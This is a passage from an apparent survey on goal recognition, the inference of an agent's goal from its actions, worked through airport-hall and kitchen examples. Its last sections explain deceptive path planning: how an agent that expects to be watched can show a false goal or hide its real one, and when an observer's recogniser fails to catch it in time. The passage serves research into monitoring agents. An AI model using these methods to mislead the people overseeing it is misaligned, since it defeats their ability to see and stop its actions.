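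The method also requires control over what agents can do. In their survey, Keren and colleagues compare removing an action to making it illegal, but a law doesn't help an observer recognize the goals of someone who breaks it. Redesign can also be used to hide goals from an observer. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats keeping goals private as another objective for the same kind of search.

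### Plans chosen to be understood

A passenger who is willing to help can choose a plan that makes their goal easy to tell from the alternatives, so the hall doesn't have to change. This is called legible planning. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* scores a plan by how close an observer's posterior comes to certainty about the true goal, averaged over the plan's steps. The agent generates a varied set of plans for its goal, simulates the observer's inference after each step of each plan, and follows the plan with the highest score.

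A passenger heading for the right gate would therefore walk right first. With β = 1 and equal priors, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula gives the right gate a probability of 0.81 after one step and 0.995 after three. If the passenger walks up first, the probability stays at 0.5 for four steps. Both routes take seven steps, so this passenger can make the goal clear without walking farther, but often the clearer route is longer. The method builds on work by Dragan and colleagues, whose robot arms follow a longer path to show which object they are reaching for.

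Sometimes no legible plan exists. In the original kitchen, for example, a cook can't reveal the dish before the water boils. To be legible, an agent also needs an accurate idea of how the observer reasons. If the observer's domain model has no kettle, a cook who uses one for efficiency will confuse them. And legibility depends on the agent's cooperation, since an agent that wants to hide its goal can use the same calculation to find the least revealing plan.

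### When the true goal is not on the list

Goal recognisers usually assume that the list contains the true goal. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that the standard definition includes this assumption. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* also requires the answer to contain at least one listed goal, which rules out "none". *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021) assumes that the candidates are exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so the agent has exactly one of them. That assumption justifies dividing by the total over the listed goals, which makes their probabilities add up to 1.

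Suppose a passenger in the open hall is heading for an exit at (5, 0) rather than either gate, and walks right five times. The table shows the 2010 formula's results when only the two gates are on the list, with β = 1 and equal priors.

| Steps right | Cost difference for the right gate | Likelihood, right gate | Likelihood, left gate | Posterior, right gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
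| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.00005 | 0.997 |

After the third step, the passenger walks past the column of the right gate, and the likelihood for that gate falls from 0.50 to 0.018. Its posterior probability still rises slightly, because the left gate fits the path even worse. When the passenger reaches the exit, the recogniser assigns the right gate a probability of 99.7 per cent.

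Better priors don't solve the problem of missing goals. Gusmão and colleagues estimate priors from an agent's past behaviour. With a tenth of the actions visible in Blocks World, these priors raised the hit rate from 22 to 68 per cent for an agent that always had the same goal. The researchers smooth the estimates so that every listed goal has a prior above zero, but an unlisted goal still gets no prior. If the agent pursues a new goal, the learned priors bias the result towards its past goals.

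The 2009 test can return an empty list, and here it rejects both gates after the fourth step. But as in the Noisy Walk, it would also reject both gates if a passenger going to the right gate overshot by one cell.

### Making room for other goals

One remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis with its own prior and likelihood. The likelihood is hard to set because the recogniser can't compute the cost of an unspecified goal. Suppose "none" has a prior of 0.1 and each gate 0.45. If the modeller sets the likelihood of "none" to a constant 0.1, the posterior probability of "none" after five steps to the right is 55 per cent. With a constant of 0.01 it is 11 per cent, so the recogniser still picks the gate. With 0.5 it is 86 per cent, but the recogniser then also gives "none" a 48 per cent probability when a passenger overshoots the gate by a single cell. A higher constant therefore catches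 more unlisted goals but raises more false alarms.

The modeller could instead treat an agent with an unlisted goal as moving at random. The chance of five random steps all going right is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001, which gives "none" a posterior of about 1 per cent. This is far too low, because someone walking to an exit is much more predictable than someone wandering.

The correct likelihood is an average over the goals that are not on the list:

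P(O | none) = Σ P(O | H) P(H | none), over the unlisted goals H

The likelihood for the exit is 0.88. If the exit is one of 20 equally probable unlisted destinations and the other 19 fit badly, the average likelihood across the 20 is 0.044 and the posterior probability of "none" is 35 per cent. But the modeller had to specify the unlisted destinations to calculate this.

Another remedy is to check how well the best candidate fits in absolute terms, which can be measured by Kaminka and colleagues' ratio of the optimal cost to the cost of the best plan that fits the observations. For the right gate, this ratio is 7/7 = 1 after three steps, 7/9 = 0.78 after four and 7/11 = 0.64 after five. With a threshold of 0.7, the recogniser would report after the fifth step that no listed goal fits.

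A passenger who wants the right gate but overshoots it by two cells would trigger the same alarm. Even a low rate of such false alarms matters if unlisted goals are rare. Suppose 1 passenger in 100 has an unlisted goal, and the threshold catches 80 per cent of those passengers but flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 passengers, it flags 80 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about one alarm in seven is right.

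The threshold also misses any unlisted goal that lies on the way to a listed one. A shop at (3, 2) is on a shortest route to the right gate, so a passenger walking to the shop by that route has a perfect ratio of 1. The domain model has no action for stopping, so the ratio stays at 1 however long the passenger remains there. Small detours are also harder to detect in long tasks, because a detour of the same length lowers the ratio less.

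Ideally, the threshold would depend on how wasteful the agent usually is. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* uses this idea to define a reference answer, which includes every goal the agent could be pursuing with no more waste than its actual plan has for the true goal. Researchers can use the reference answer to score a recogniser in tests, where they know the true goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal can only estimate the waste from the agent's past behaviour.

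The modeller can also generate more candidates. In a hall of 11 × 11 cells with the entrance in the middle of the bottom row, every cell could be a candidate. After five steps to the right, the exit ranks first with a probability of 12 per cent, and the right gate falls to 0.2 per cent. The recogniser no longer assigns a high probability to the wrong goal, but the exit's probability is still low because the same five steps could begin an optimal route to any of the ten cells above it.

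Adding candidates also adds goals that look alike. With every cell on the list, the wcd rises from 4 to 14, because an agent can walk 14 steps to the cell next to a top corner and still be on an optimal route to the corner itself. Recomputing the 2010 formula takes 242 planner calls per step instead of 4. Recognisers that learn may also need more training for each added goal, as does *GRAIL* (2026), which learns by imitation. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most recognisers have to restart when the list changes, and aims to avoid this.

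In domains with many facts, listing every possible goal is impossible. Thirty true-or-false facts already allow about a billion complete final states. Someone therefore has to decide which goals are worth listing, and auditors of an AI agent would face the same choice. *GRAIL* lists its closed set of goals as a limitation and suggests handling unlisted goals with goal discovery and novelty detection, which flags behaviour unlike anything seen before.

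### Goals that a final state describes badly

The standard definition describes a goal by the facts that must hold at the end, so some goals are hard to list even when the modeller knows about them. Suppose the cook wants both an egg and pasta, and spends 26 minutes filling and heating the pot, boiling the egg and then boiling the pasta. If the list contains only the two separate dishes, Δ is 7 for pasta and 10 for the egg. With β = 1 per minute, the recogniser assigns pasta a probability of 95 per cent, although the cook wanted the egg just as much.

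Masters and Vered note that a modeller can arguably combine several unordered goals into one, which here would be "pasta cooked and egg cooked". But even 10 separate tasks have 1,023 possible combinations.

Masters and Vered add that an ordered sequence of goals can't be combined in this way. For example, the egg may have to be ready before the pasta, but the final state is the same whichever came first. The modeller would have to add a fact that records the order, much like Ramírez and Geffner's markers.

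Ongoing goals have no final state. Suppose the cook's job is to keep the water hot all morning. The closest ordinary goal is "water boiling", which takes 9 minutes. If the cook heats the pot three times, a plan that contains these actions takes 25 minutes, so Δ is 16. Every reheating makes the goal look less likely, even though the goal requires reheating. A better model would include time and cooling, and would score the agent on how long the water stayed hot.

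A prohibition limits how an agent may reach its goal. Suppose the kitchen has an electric kettle that the cook isn't allowed to use, so pasta takes 19 minutes instead of 15. A recogniser whose model omits this rule calculates a Δ of 4 for pasta, which makes the cook look wasteful. The modeller can fix this by adding the fact "kettle unused", which starts out true and becomes false if the cook uses the kettle. The candidate goals "pasta cooked" and "pasta cooked, kettle unused" then have different optimal plans.

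"Kettle unused" does not work as a goal by itself, because it already holds at the start and the optimal plan is to do nothing. Combining it with "pasta boiled" gives a goal that is recognisable only when using the kettle would save the cook effort. In a kitchen without a kettle, a cook who obeys a ban on kettles and one who would ignore it both fill the pot, heat it and boil the pasta, so the two candidate goals have the same plan.

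## Actors that plan badly or act wastefully

A cook who obeys a ban on the electric kettle looks wasteful to an observer who doesn't know about the ban. Apparent waste can also have other causes. For example, the cook might spend 9 minutes filling and heating the pot even though the kettle is allowed and would take only 5.

The cook may have picked up the pot absent-mindedly, which is a random slip. Or the cook may have started with the pot because it was closest, without planning far enough ahead to compare it with the kettle. The cook may also believe, wrongly, that the kettle is broken. Finally, the cook may dislike the noise of the kettle and be happy to spend four minutes avoiding it. In that case the plan is fine and the observer has the costs wrong. (A cook might also waste time on purpose to mislead the observer, which is a separate problem.)

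The cause of the waste affects what the cook will do next. After a random slip, the cook will probably use the kettle next time. A cook who thinks the kettle is broken will start using it once someone shows that it works, but one who hates its noise never will. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula assigns a lower probability to more wasteful behavior, regardless of its cause.

### Waste that fits no goal

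An observer who doesn't know the goal can't easily tell which actions are wasteful, because a good first step towards one goal is often a detour on the way to another. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, therefore study behaviour that is wasteful whatever the goal. Masters and Sardiña (2021), in *Expecting the unexpected*, later extended this work. They call an observation sequence O′ uniformly less rational than O if it adds the same extra cost k to every candidate goal:

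c(G, O′) − c(G, O) = k > 0, for every G

Using the pot instead of the kettle adds 4 minutes whether the actor is making pasta or an egg. Walking in a circle likewise adds the same distance to the trip, whatever the destination.

An observer who sees an agent walk in circles should become less sure of its goal, or at least no surer. Masters and Sardina show that the 2010 formula makes the observer surer. In their example, an agent on an 11 × 11 grid has three candidate goals, here called X, Y and Z. It follows an optimal path towards X until it reaches a certain cell, then loops back to that cell repeatedly. The probabilities they report correspond to optimal costs of 12.07 for X, 10 for Y and 9.07 for Z, and to a cost of 17.66 per loop. When the agent first reaches the cell, Δ is 0 for X, 4.14 for Y and 8.83 for Z.

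The table gives the probability of X under four formulas. Kaminka and colleagues use the ratio formula. The self-modulating formula, explained below, is Masters and Sardina's own.

| Loops walked | 2010 formula, β = 1 | 2010 formula, β = 0.1 | Ratio formula | Self-modulating formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.969 | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.466 | 0.416 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.430 |
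| 9 | 0.984 | 0.482 | 0.393 | 0.338 |

With β = 1, the first loop raises the probability of X from 0.969 to 0.984, which halves the probability that the agent has one of the other goals. The cause is the 1 in the denominator of the formula, 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ)). With equal priors, the odds of X against Y are:

(1 + exp(β Δ(Y))) / (1 + exp(β Δ(X)))

Before the loop, the odds are (1 + 63) / (1 + 1) = 32. The loop adds 17.66 to both cost differences, which makes both exponentials so large that the 1s hardly matter, and the odds rise to exp(4.14), or about 63. Before the loop, the 1 halves the score of a goal that fits perfectly but barely changes the score of one that fits badly, and the loop removes this disadvantage. Masters and Sardina prove that uniform waste always raises the probability of a goal that was already the clear favourite.

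Without the 1, the posterior is proportional to exp(−β Δ). Any cost shared by all the goals cancels out, so the probability of X stays at 0.984, its value before the first loop. This is correct if β is fixed, because a loop that is equally wasteful for all goals is not evidence for any of them. But the loop is evidence that the agent is less sensitive to cost than the assumed β implies, so β should fall.

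The ratio formula, which divides a goal's optimal cost by its cost with the observations, has a different flaw. It favours distant goals when an agent wastes effort, because the same detour lowers the ratio less on a longer trip. If the agent walks two loops that return to its starting point, it makes no progress towards any goal, but the probability of X rises from 0.33 to 0.37 because X is the farthest away. In another example, the agent zigzags between the goals, and by the end the ratio formula ranks them in exactly the opposite order to the cost difference. Masters and Sardina note that the method of Sohrabi and colleagues instead penalises distant goals, because an optimal path to a distant goal includes more places where the sensors should have detected the agent but did not.

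### A formula that lowers its own confidence

Masters and Sardina use the ratio to set β. Their rationality measure, RM, is the highest ratio among the candidate goals:

RM = max over G of c(G) / c(G, O)

β = RM^γ

P(G | O) is proportional to exp(−β Δ(G, O))

The constant γ determines how quickly confidence falls as waste increases. If the agent's actions are optimal for at least one candidate goal, RM and β are both 1. For the cook who uses the pot, the ratio is 15/19 for pasta and 12/16 for the egg, so RM is 0.79.

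In the looping example, the best plan for X costs 12.07 + 17.66 = 29.73 after one loop. RM is therefore 12.07 / 29.73 = 0.41, and with γ = 2, β is 0.165. Since Δ is 4.14 higher for Y than for X, Y's score is exp(−0.165 × 4.14) = 0.51 times X's. For Z, the factor is exp(−0.165 × 8.83) = 0.23. Dividing these relative scores by their total, 1.74, gives probabilities of 0.575 for X, 0.29 for Y and 0.13 for Z. After nine loops, the three goals are almost equally probable.

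The self-modulating formula also overreacts less to the zigzagging agent. At one point, the 2010 formula gives Z a probability of 0.98, and about six steps later it gives X 0.995. The self-modulating formula gives 0.63 and 0.60 at the same points.

Masters and Sardina also state a theorem that the gap between the probabilities of any two distinguishable goals shrinks as waste grows, but their figures contradict it. The first loop widens the gap between Y and Z from 0.02 to 0.16, because both gain probability from X. When the waste is uniform, the ratio between two goals' probabilities does move towards 1.

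The new formula can't improve the hit rate, because it ranks the goals in the same order as the 2010 formula. It only changes the probabilities, and the two example paths don't show whether the new probabilities are accurate. RM also can't rise during a task, since requiring a plan to include more observations never lowers its cost. If an agent wanders at first and then walks straight to its goal, the early wandering still limits the recogniser's confidence at the end. Masters and Sardina leave this problem to future work.

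A low RM also doesn't show why the agent's behaviour looks wasteful. The passenger who walks five steps right to an unlisted exit has an RM of 7/11 = 0.64. With γ = 2, this lowers the probability of the right gate only from 99.7 to 92 per cent, so the recogniser treats the passenger as a careless walker who is still probably going to the gate.

### Agents that plan only part of the way

An agent that makes a planning mistake often sets off purposefully in the wrong direction, notices the problem and turns back. Random slips do not usually follow this pattern. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then plans again.

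Each time the agent needs a plan, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it can examine. With the standard settings, the budget averages 38 states. The agent then runs a randomised version of A* search. The probability that it examines a given state next is proportional to

exp(−f / γ)

where f is the estimated total cost of a plan through that state. Here γ controls how random the search is and has nothing to do with Masters and Sardina's constant. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it selected. It plans again when it gets there, or earlier if something unexpected happens.

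To apply Bayes' rule exactly, the recogniser would have to sum the probabilities of all the partial plans the agent might have made, and there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which tracks a sample of weighted guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the recogniser moves every guess one step forward along its plan, and runs the limited search again for any guess whose plan has ended. It then multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of the observation under that guess. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the recogniser copies those and drops guesses with little weight. The estimated probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal.

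This method can infer an agent's goal even when its plan fails. In one test domain, an agent moves through a maze to reach one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In one example, the agent needs two more keys to get the blue gem, but it uses its first key on a door that only brings it closer, and then it can never reach the gem. Under the 2010 formula, the cost of reaching the blue gem becomes infinite, and the probability that it is the goal falls to zero. The new method correctly identifies the blue gem as the goal, because a planner with a small search budget could easily make this mistake on the way there.

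Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with a recogniser that assumes random slips, using a Boltzmann distribution over single actions. They also tested a version of that recogniser that had unrealistic access to all the observed paths in advance. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal ranked first after a quarter and after three-quarters of the path.

| Domain (candidate goals) | Limited planning: 25% of path | 75% | Random slips: 25% | 75% | Random slips, paths known in advance: 25% | 75% |
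|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53 | 67 | 33 | 92 | 42 | 86 |
| Maze with gems (3) | 74 | 74 | 33 | 33 | 44 | 80 |
| Block Words (5) | 78 | 91 | 42 | 56 | 73 | 96 |
| Intrusion (20) | 65 | 87 | 5 | 5 | 94 | 100 |

The ordinary random-slip recogniser did no better than chance in the maze and intrusion domains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that its calculation converged only in the taxi domain, so these scores are weak evidence for or against the assumption of random slips. The version with advance access is a better test. It did worse than the limited-planning method early in the path in three of the four domains, but better in all four after three-quarters of the path. The limited-planning method's clearest practical advantage is speed. In the intrusion domain it took an average of 28 seconds per step, compared with 1,069 for the ordinary random-slip recogniser.

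The tests also favoured the new method, because the suboptimal paths came from the same model of limited planning that it assumes. The method's score after three-quarters of the path fell from 73 to 53 per cent when the agents in the maze had an average budget of 8 states instead of 38. On paths from five human volunteers, it scored 79 per cent in the maze and 73 per cent in Block Words. These results are encouraging because the volunteers may not have planned in the way the method assumes, but the sample was small.

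In another pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through the maze and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method and 0.51 with the random-slip version that had advance access. One reason for the difference is that random slips make it fairly probable that an agent will undo its last few actions. When an agent turned back, people quickly gave up on the goal it had been approaching, while the random-slip version continued to rate that goal highly.

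### Mistaken beliefs and unknown preferences

A plan that looks bad to the observer may be optimal given what the agent believes. *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind*, by Persiani and Hellström, gives the example of an AI system that manages a building and knows which doors are closed. A person walks towards a closed door without first fetching the key, which makes sense if the person wrongly believes the door is open.

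Their recogniser infers beliefs and goals together. It looks for combinations that make the observed actions as close to optimal as possible, and scores each one by

exp(τ · (optimal cost − cost of the best plan that contains the observations))

where the constant τ plays the same role as β. With τ = 1 and costs in minutes, the cook who heats the pot scores exp(−4) = 0.02 if the cook knows that the kettle works, and 1 if the cook thinks it is broken.

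However, a false belief can make almost any behaviour look rational. If the passenger walking to the unlisted exit thought the right gate was there, the walk would be an optimal plan for reaching it. A recogniser that can attribute any belief to the actor may therefore explain away evidence that the true goal is not on its list. To prevent this, the modeller has to give unlikely beliefs a low prior probability.

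An agent with correct beliefs may still have preferences that the observer's cost function leaves out. *GRAIL* describes a person who can walk to a grocery shop by going north then east, or east then north. Both routes take the same time, but the person always goes north first to pass through a park. One day the person sets off east. An observer who considers only distance would find the grocery shop and the person's workplace, which is to the southeast, equally good explanations, but an observer who knows the habit can infer that the person is going to work.

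GRAIL, developed by Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, learns such habits by imitation. It trains a separate policy for each goal on recordings of agents pursuing that goal. It then compares the actions each policy would take with the observed actions, and selects the goal whose policy has the smallest average error.

They recreated the park example on a small grid, with two goals and agents that always preferred a particular route to each. With the first 20 to 40 per cent of the path visible, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score. A recogniser that had learned efficient routes by reinforcement learning scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about what guessing would achieve. In another test, the agents made pointless turns before every action. With six goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, GRAIL's three versions scored between 0.77 and 0.84, and the other recogniser scored 0.57. But when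 the agents took optimal paths to one of two goals and only a tenth of the path was visible, the other recogniser scored slightly higher.

The researchers programmed these habits themselves and used the same ones in training and testing. The results show that imitation can capture a consistent habit from labelled examples, but a change in the agent's habit could mislead a recogniser trained this way.

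### How people recognise wasteful movements

Human observers also seem to use what they know about an agent's usual behaviour. In an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush, 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two equally distant targets and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which one it was heading for. Each person saw 14 movements in random order, seven towards each target, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

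*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (Treger and Kaminka, 2022) reports that people tended to respond fastest to the movement that stayed farthest from the other target. For one target this was the straight line, but for the other it was the most curved and least efficient movement. If people judged goals by efficiency, they should have recognised the straight movement first for both targets. They were slowest when a movement began like one of the movements towards the other target, even though they never saw the two together.

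Treger and Kaminka simulated the experiment and measured when different recognisers settled on the correct target. The 2010 formula, the ratio formula and Masters and Sardina's simplified cost difference all settled at the same points. These points explained 39 per cent of the variation in people's response times, but only 9 per cent for one of the two targets.

The researchers suspect that people learned to expect curved movements during the first few trials. They built a recogniser that compares the observed movement with a library of known ones. If it matches one, that movement's target scores 1. Otherwise, the recogniser projects a path that continues to the nearest point on a known path and then goes straight to the target. It divides the optimal cost by the projected path's cost and keeps the highest score for each target. R² rose to 0.69 with all 14 movements in the library, and was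 0.80 when the researchers removed the observed movement each time.

This fits the idea that people combine past examples with an expectation of efficiency, but the evidence comes from a single task with only 14 movements. Treger and Kaminka also point out that any library-based recogniser would probably have done well with the complete library. The experiment measured how people recognise goals, which isn't necessarily the most accurate method.

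### Separating preferences from planning

All of these methods make assumptions about how the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that such assumptions are unavoidable, because behaviour alone can't show what an irrational agent wants. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the argument also applies to goals.

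Armstrong and Mindermann describe preferences by a reward function R, which gives every action in every state a score. A planner p turns R into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every state. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer knows the entire policy, so a lack of data can't be the problem. Their argument has five steps.

1. The agent's behaviour depends on both its preferences and its planner, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R.

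2. Any preferences are compatible with any behaviour. For every R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Observation alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

3. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. One absurd explanation is that the agent wants nothing and follows π mechanically. Another is that its only desire at each moment is to take exactly the action that π specifies. A program that already contains π needs only a little more code to describe either of these. No explanation can be much simpler, because p and R together have to generate π.

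4. Simplicity also can't distinguish preferences from their opposites. If a planner p with the reward R produces π, then so does the reversed planner with the reward −R. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

5. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably much more complex than the simplest ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person.

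Different combinations of goals and planning ability can explain the same behaviour. A cook who makes pasta may want pasta and plan well, may want to avoid making pasta and always choose the worst possible plan for avoiding it, or may want nothing and be following a routine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would lead the observer to an absurd explanation.

The mistake could be harmful if someone acted on it. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy an assistant adopts, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Regret is the value the assistant loses compared with the best policy for that reward function. Observation alone can't rule out any reward function, including this one.

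Some steps in this argument are more secure than others. The second is a simple proof. The third and fourth depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, because someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language with short programs for basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, which is true of most standard languages. The fifth step is a conjecture that they support with examples. Even if it is false, the fourth step still shows that simplicity can't distinguish a preference from its opposite.

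### What an observer can add

A goal recogniser can exclude goals such as "take exactly the actions that the cook takes" and "avoid making pasta" by choosing from a short list of sensible goals, but it still needs an assumption about the planner. In the grid example with the goals M, L and R, the agent's first step up makes M the most probable goal only because β is positive. Setting β to −1 describes an agent that prefers less efficient plans. M's probability after the same step then falls from 0.47 to 0.11, and L and R rise to 0.45 each.

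Knowing how the planner works helps more. If the observer knows the planner p, it can exclude every goal that would not lead p to produce the observed behaviour. Knowing p is realistic for a navigation program whose code the observer can read. Several goals may still remain, as when two dishes require the same first steps.

An observer has at best an approximate model of how a person plans, and an incorrect model can be misleading. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the assumption that mistakes are random fails when someone keeps making the same one. The recogniser then treats the mistake as evidence of what the person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model can explain some repeated mistakes as the result of limited planning, but not a bias unrelated to how far ahead the person plans.

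Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about which preferences are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't derive these from observations alone. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions. They hope that a few of them and enough data would let the observer infer the rest.

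Goal recognisers already contain assumptions of this kind. The 2010 formula assumes that agents prefer lower-cost plans. Gusmão and colleagues point out that almost all probabilistic recognisers assume that every candidate goal is equally probable at the start. *GRAIL* gets its information from the labels on its training data. Someone has to know that a recorded walk was a trip to the grocery shop, because this can't be determined from the walk alone.

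The choice between explanations matters when an observer wants to predict what the agent will do in new situations. If the observer knows the entire policy, every explanation of it predicts the same actions. But in practice, an observer has seen the agent in only a few situations, and different explanations can lead to different predictions about others. For example, if the guests ask for eggs instead of pasta, a cook who wants to please them will change the plan, but one who is following a routine will still boil the pasta.

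## Actors that mislead the observer

An observer who knows how an agent plans can still draw the wrong conclusion if the agent sets out to mislead. An agent that expects to be watched can run a goal recogniser on its own possible actions, see what each would suggest, and choose those that would mislead the observer. Researchers in deceptive planning study how long this can work and what an observer can do about it.

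### Showing a false goal and hiding the real one

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) defines deception by its effect on a recogniser. A step is truthful if it leaves the agent's real goal more probable than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise, including when there is a tie.

Suppose a larger airport hall has its entrance at (0, 0), a left gate at (−4, 6) and a right gate at (4, 6). Passengers move one cell at a time, so each gate is ten steps from the entrance and the gates are eight steps apart. The recogniser uses the simplified cost difference Δ₂, which compares the remaining cost to each goal with the optimal cost from the start. Its priors are equal and β is 1.

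If a passenger who wants the right gate walks right first, the observer assigns that gate a probability of 0.88 after one step. If the passenger walks six steps up before turning right, each gate's probability stays at 0.5 until the turn. If the passenger visits the left gate first, the left gate's probability is 0.9997 when the passenger arrives there.

Visiting the left gate is simulation, or "showing the false", because it makes a false goal look more probable than the real one. Walking straight up is dissimulation, or "hiding the real", because the observer can't tell which goal is the real one. Masters and Sardina measure simulation by how far the false goal's probability exceeds the real one's, and dissimulation by entropy, which is highest when all the goals look equally probable.

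An actor that shows a false goal also hides its real one. Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic*, point out that hiding something also gives a false impression. For example, someone who hides coins in a jar makes it seem that there is no money in the house.

Visiting the left gate first takes 18 steps instead of 10, but walking straight up adds no steps. Hiding the real goal also added less distance than faking another when Masters and Sardina compared several strategies on 50 navigation problems from computer games. Heading for a false goal first made paths 74 per cent longer on average than optimal ones. Among the strategies that stayed deceptive for as long as possible, the one with the shortest paths added only 15 per cent. A recogniser that looks for wasted effort would therefore often find little.

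The definition also doesn't depend on the actor's intentions. An honest passenger who likes to walk straight up takes the same six deceptive steps as one who is hiding something. In the same experiment, 40 per cent of the ordinary optimal paths were deceptive halfway to the point where the real goal must rank first. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey, describes a similar ambiguity in agents trained to deceive and defines this ambiguity as choosing actions that fit several reward functions at once.

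### The radius of maximum probability

An agent on its way to a listed goal can't mislead this recogniser forever. Let s be the start, n the agent's current location, g its real goal and g′ a rival. The recogniser ranks g ahead of g′ when Δ₂ is lower for g:

c(n, g) − c(s, g) < c(n, g′) − c(s, g′)

Being close to g puts a limit on how close the agent can be to g′. By the triangle inequality, going from g to g′ through n can't be cheaper than going directly. If costs are the same in both directions, this means that

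c(n, g′) ≥ c(g, g′) − c(n, g).

Substituting this lowest possible value into the first inequality and solving for c(n, g) gives

c(n, g) < ½ · [c(g, g′) + c(s, g) − c(s, g′)].

Whenever this holds, g ranks ahead of g′. The radius of maximum probability is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all rivals g′. The recogniser always ranks g first at locations closer to g than this radius. The formula gives a lower bound, because there may be no location exactly where g and a rival would tie, in which case the true radius is slightly larger.

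In the hall, the radius for the right gate is (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4. A passenger at (0, 6) is four steps from both gates, and the recogniser can't distinguish them. The right gate is sure to rank first only when the passenger is fewer than four steps from it. Unlike worst-case distinctiveness, which limits how many steps an agent can spend on a shared route, the radius applies however much the agent wanders, because Δ₂ ignores the route.

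The radius depends on a rival's distance from the entrance as well as from the real goal, so the nearest rival doesn't always set it. If a rival were eight steps from the real goal and four from the entrance, the radius would be (8 + 10 − 4) / 2 = 7. If it were instead 18 steps from the entrance, directly beyond the real goal, the radius would be 0. A shop on the way to a gate has a radius of 0 because the gate lies directly beyond it, so the recogniser may not rank the shop first until the passenger has stopped there. Adding candidates to the list can shrink the radius but never enlarge it.

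A gate can also rank first while being only slightly more probable than the other. After one step from (0, 6) towards the right gate, that gate has a probability of 0.88 with β = 1 but only 0.55 with β = 0.1. The formula assumes equal priors. If the left gate was ten times as probable beforehand, the radius shrinks from 4 to about 2.8 with β = 1, and with β = 0.1 the left gate still ranks first even when the passenger is standing at the right one.

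A false belief can also last longer if the observer reuses its own conclusions. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) models what a fallible, human-like observer believes. Among other changes, it uses the probabilities after each step as the priors for the next. In the Noisy Walk, this leaves D more probable than E even after the agent has arrived at E.

The updating counts early evidence repeatedly because each new score already covers the whole path. This is meant to model a plausible human error, not to find the true goal more accurately. The radius's guarantee therefore applies only to a particular formula, and a person watching the same passenger may stay wrong for longer.

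### When the guarantee fails or comes too late

The derivation assumes that going from n to g has the same cost as going from g to n, which may be false if there are one-way doors. Suppose two exits are each ten steps from the entrance, and the last step to each goes through a one-way door from the same corridor. Walking from one exit to the other takes 30 steps around the building. The formula gives a radius of (30 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 15, so the true exit should rank first from the beginning. In fact, the passenger can stand one step from both doors with the exits still tied. To find the correct radius, the modeller must compute the probabilities at locations further and further from the goal until reaching a deceptive location.

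The guarantee also covers only listed goals. A deceiver with an unlisted goal needs no false trail if its direct route resembles a route to a harmless goal.

A correct radius doesn't show whether the observer will have time to act. A guard who needs five steps to reach the right gate may have to set off while the gates are still tied. A radius measured in cost can also correspond to a single action. In the original kitchen, pasta and egg are tied under Δ₂ when the water boils. The next action, boiling one of them, takes several minutes, but if the recogniser receives it only once it is complete, the goal becomes clear only when the cook achieves it. An observer who wants to prevent an irreversible last step like this one has to act while the ranking is still uncertain.

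### How people judged suspicious behaviour

People who monitor security cameras often have to make this kind of decision. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how 30 people recruited online responded to agents that might be dangerous. The participants watched animations of warehouse robots that might steal boxes, hospital robots that might sabotage a scanner, and vehicles that might bring together the ingredients of an explosive. They could press "Safe" or "Suspicious", and pressing "Suspicious" allowed them to press "Stop". They gave 430 valid judgements.

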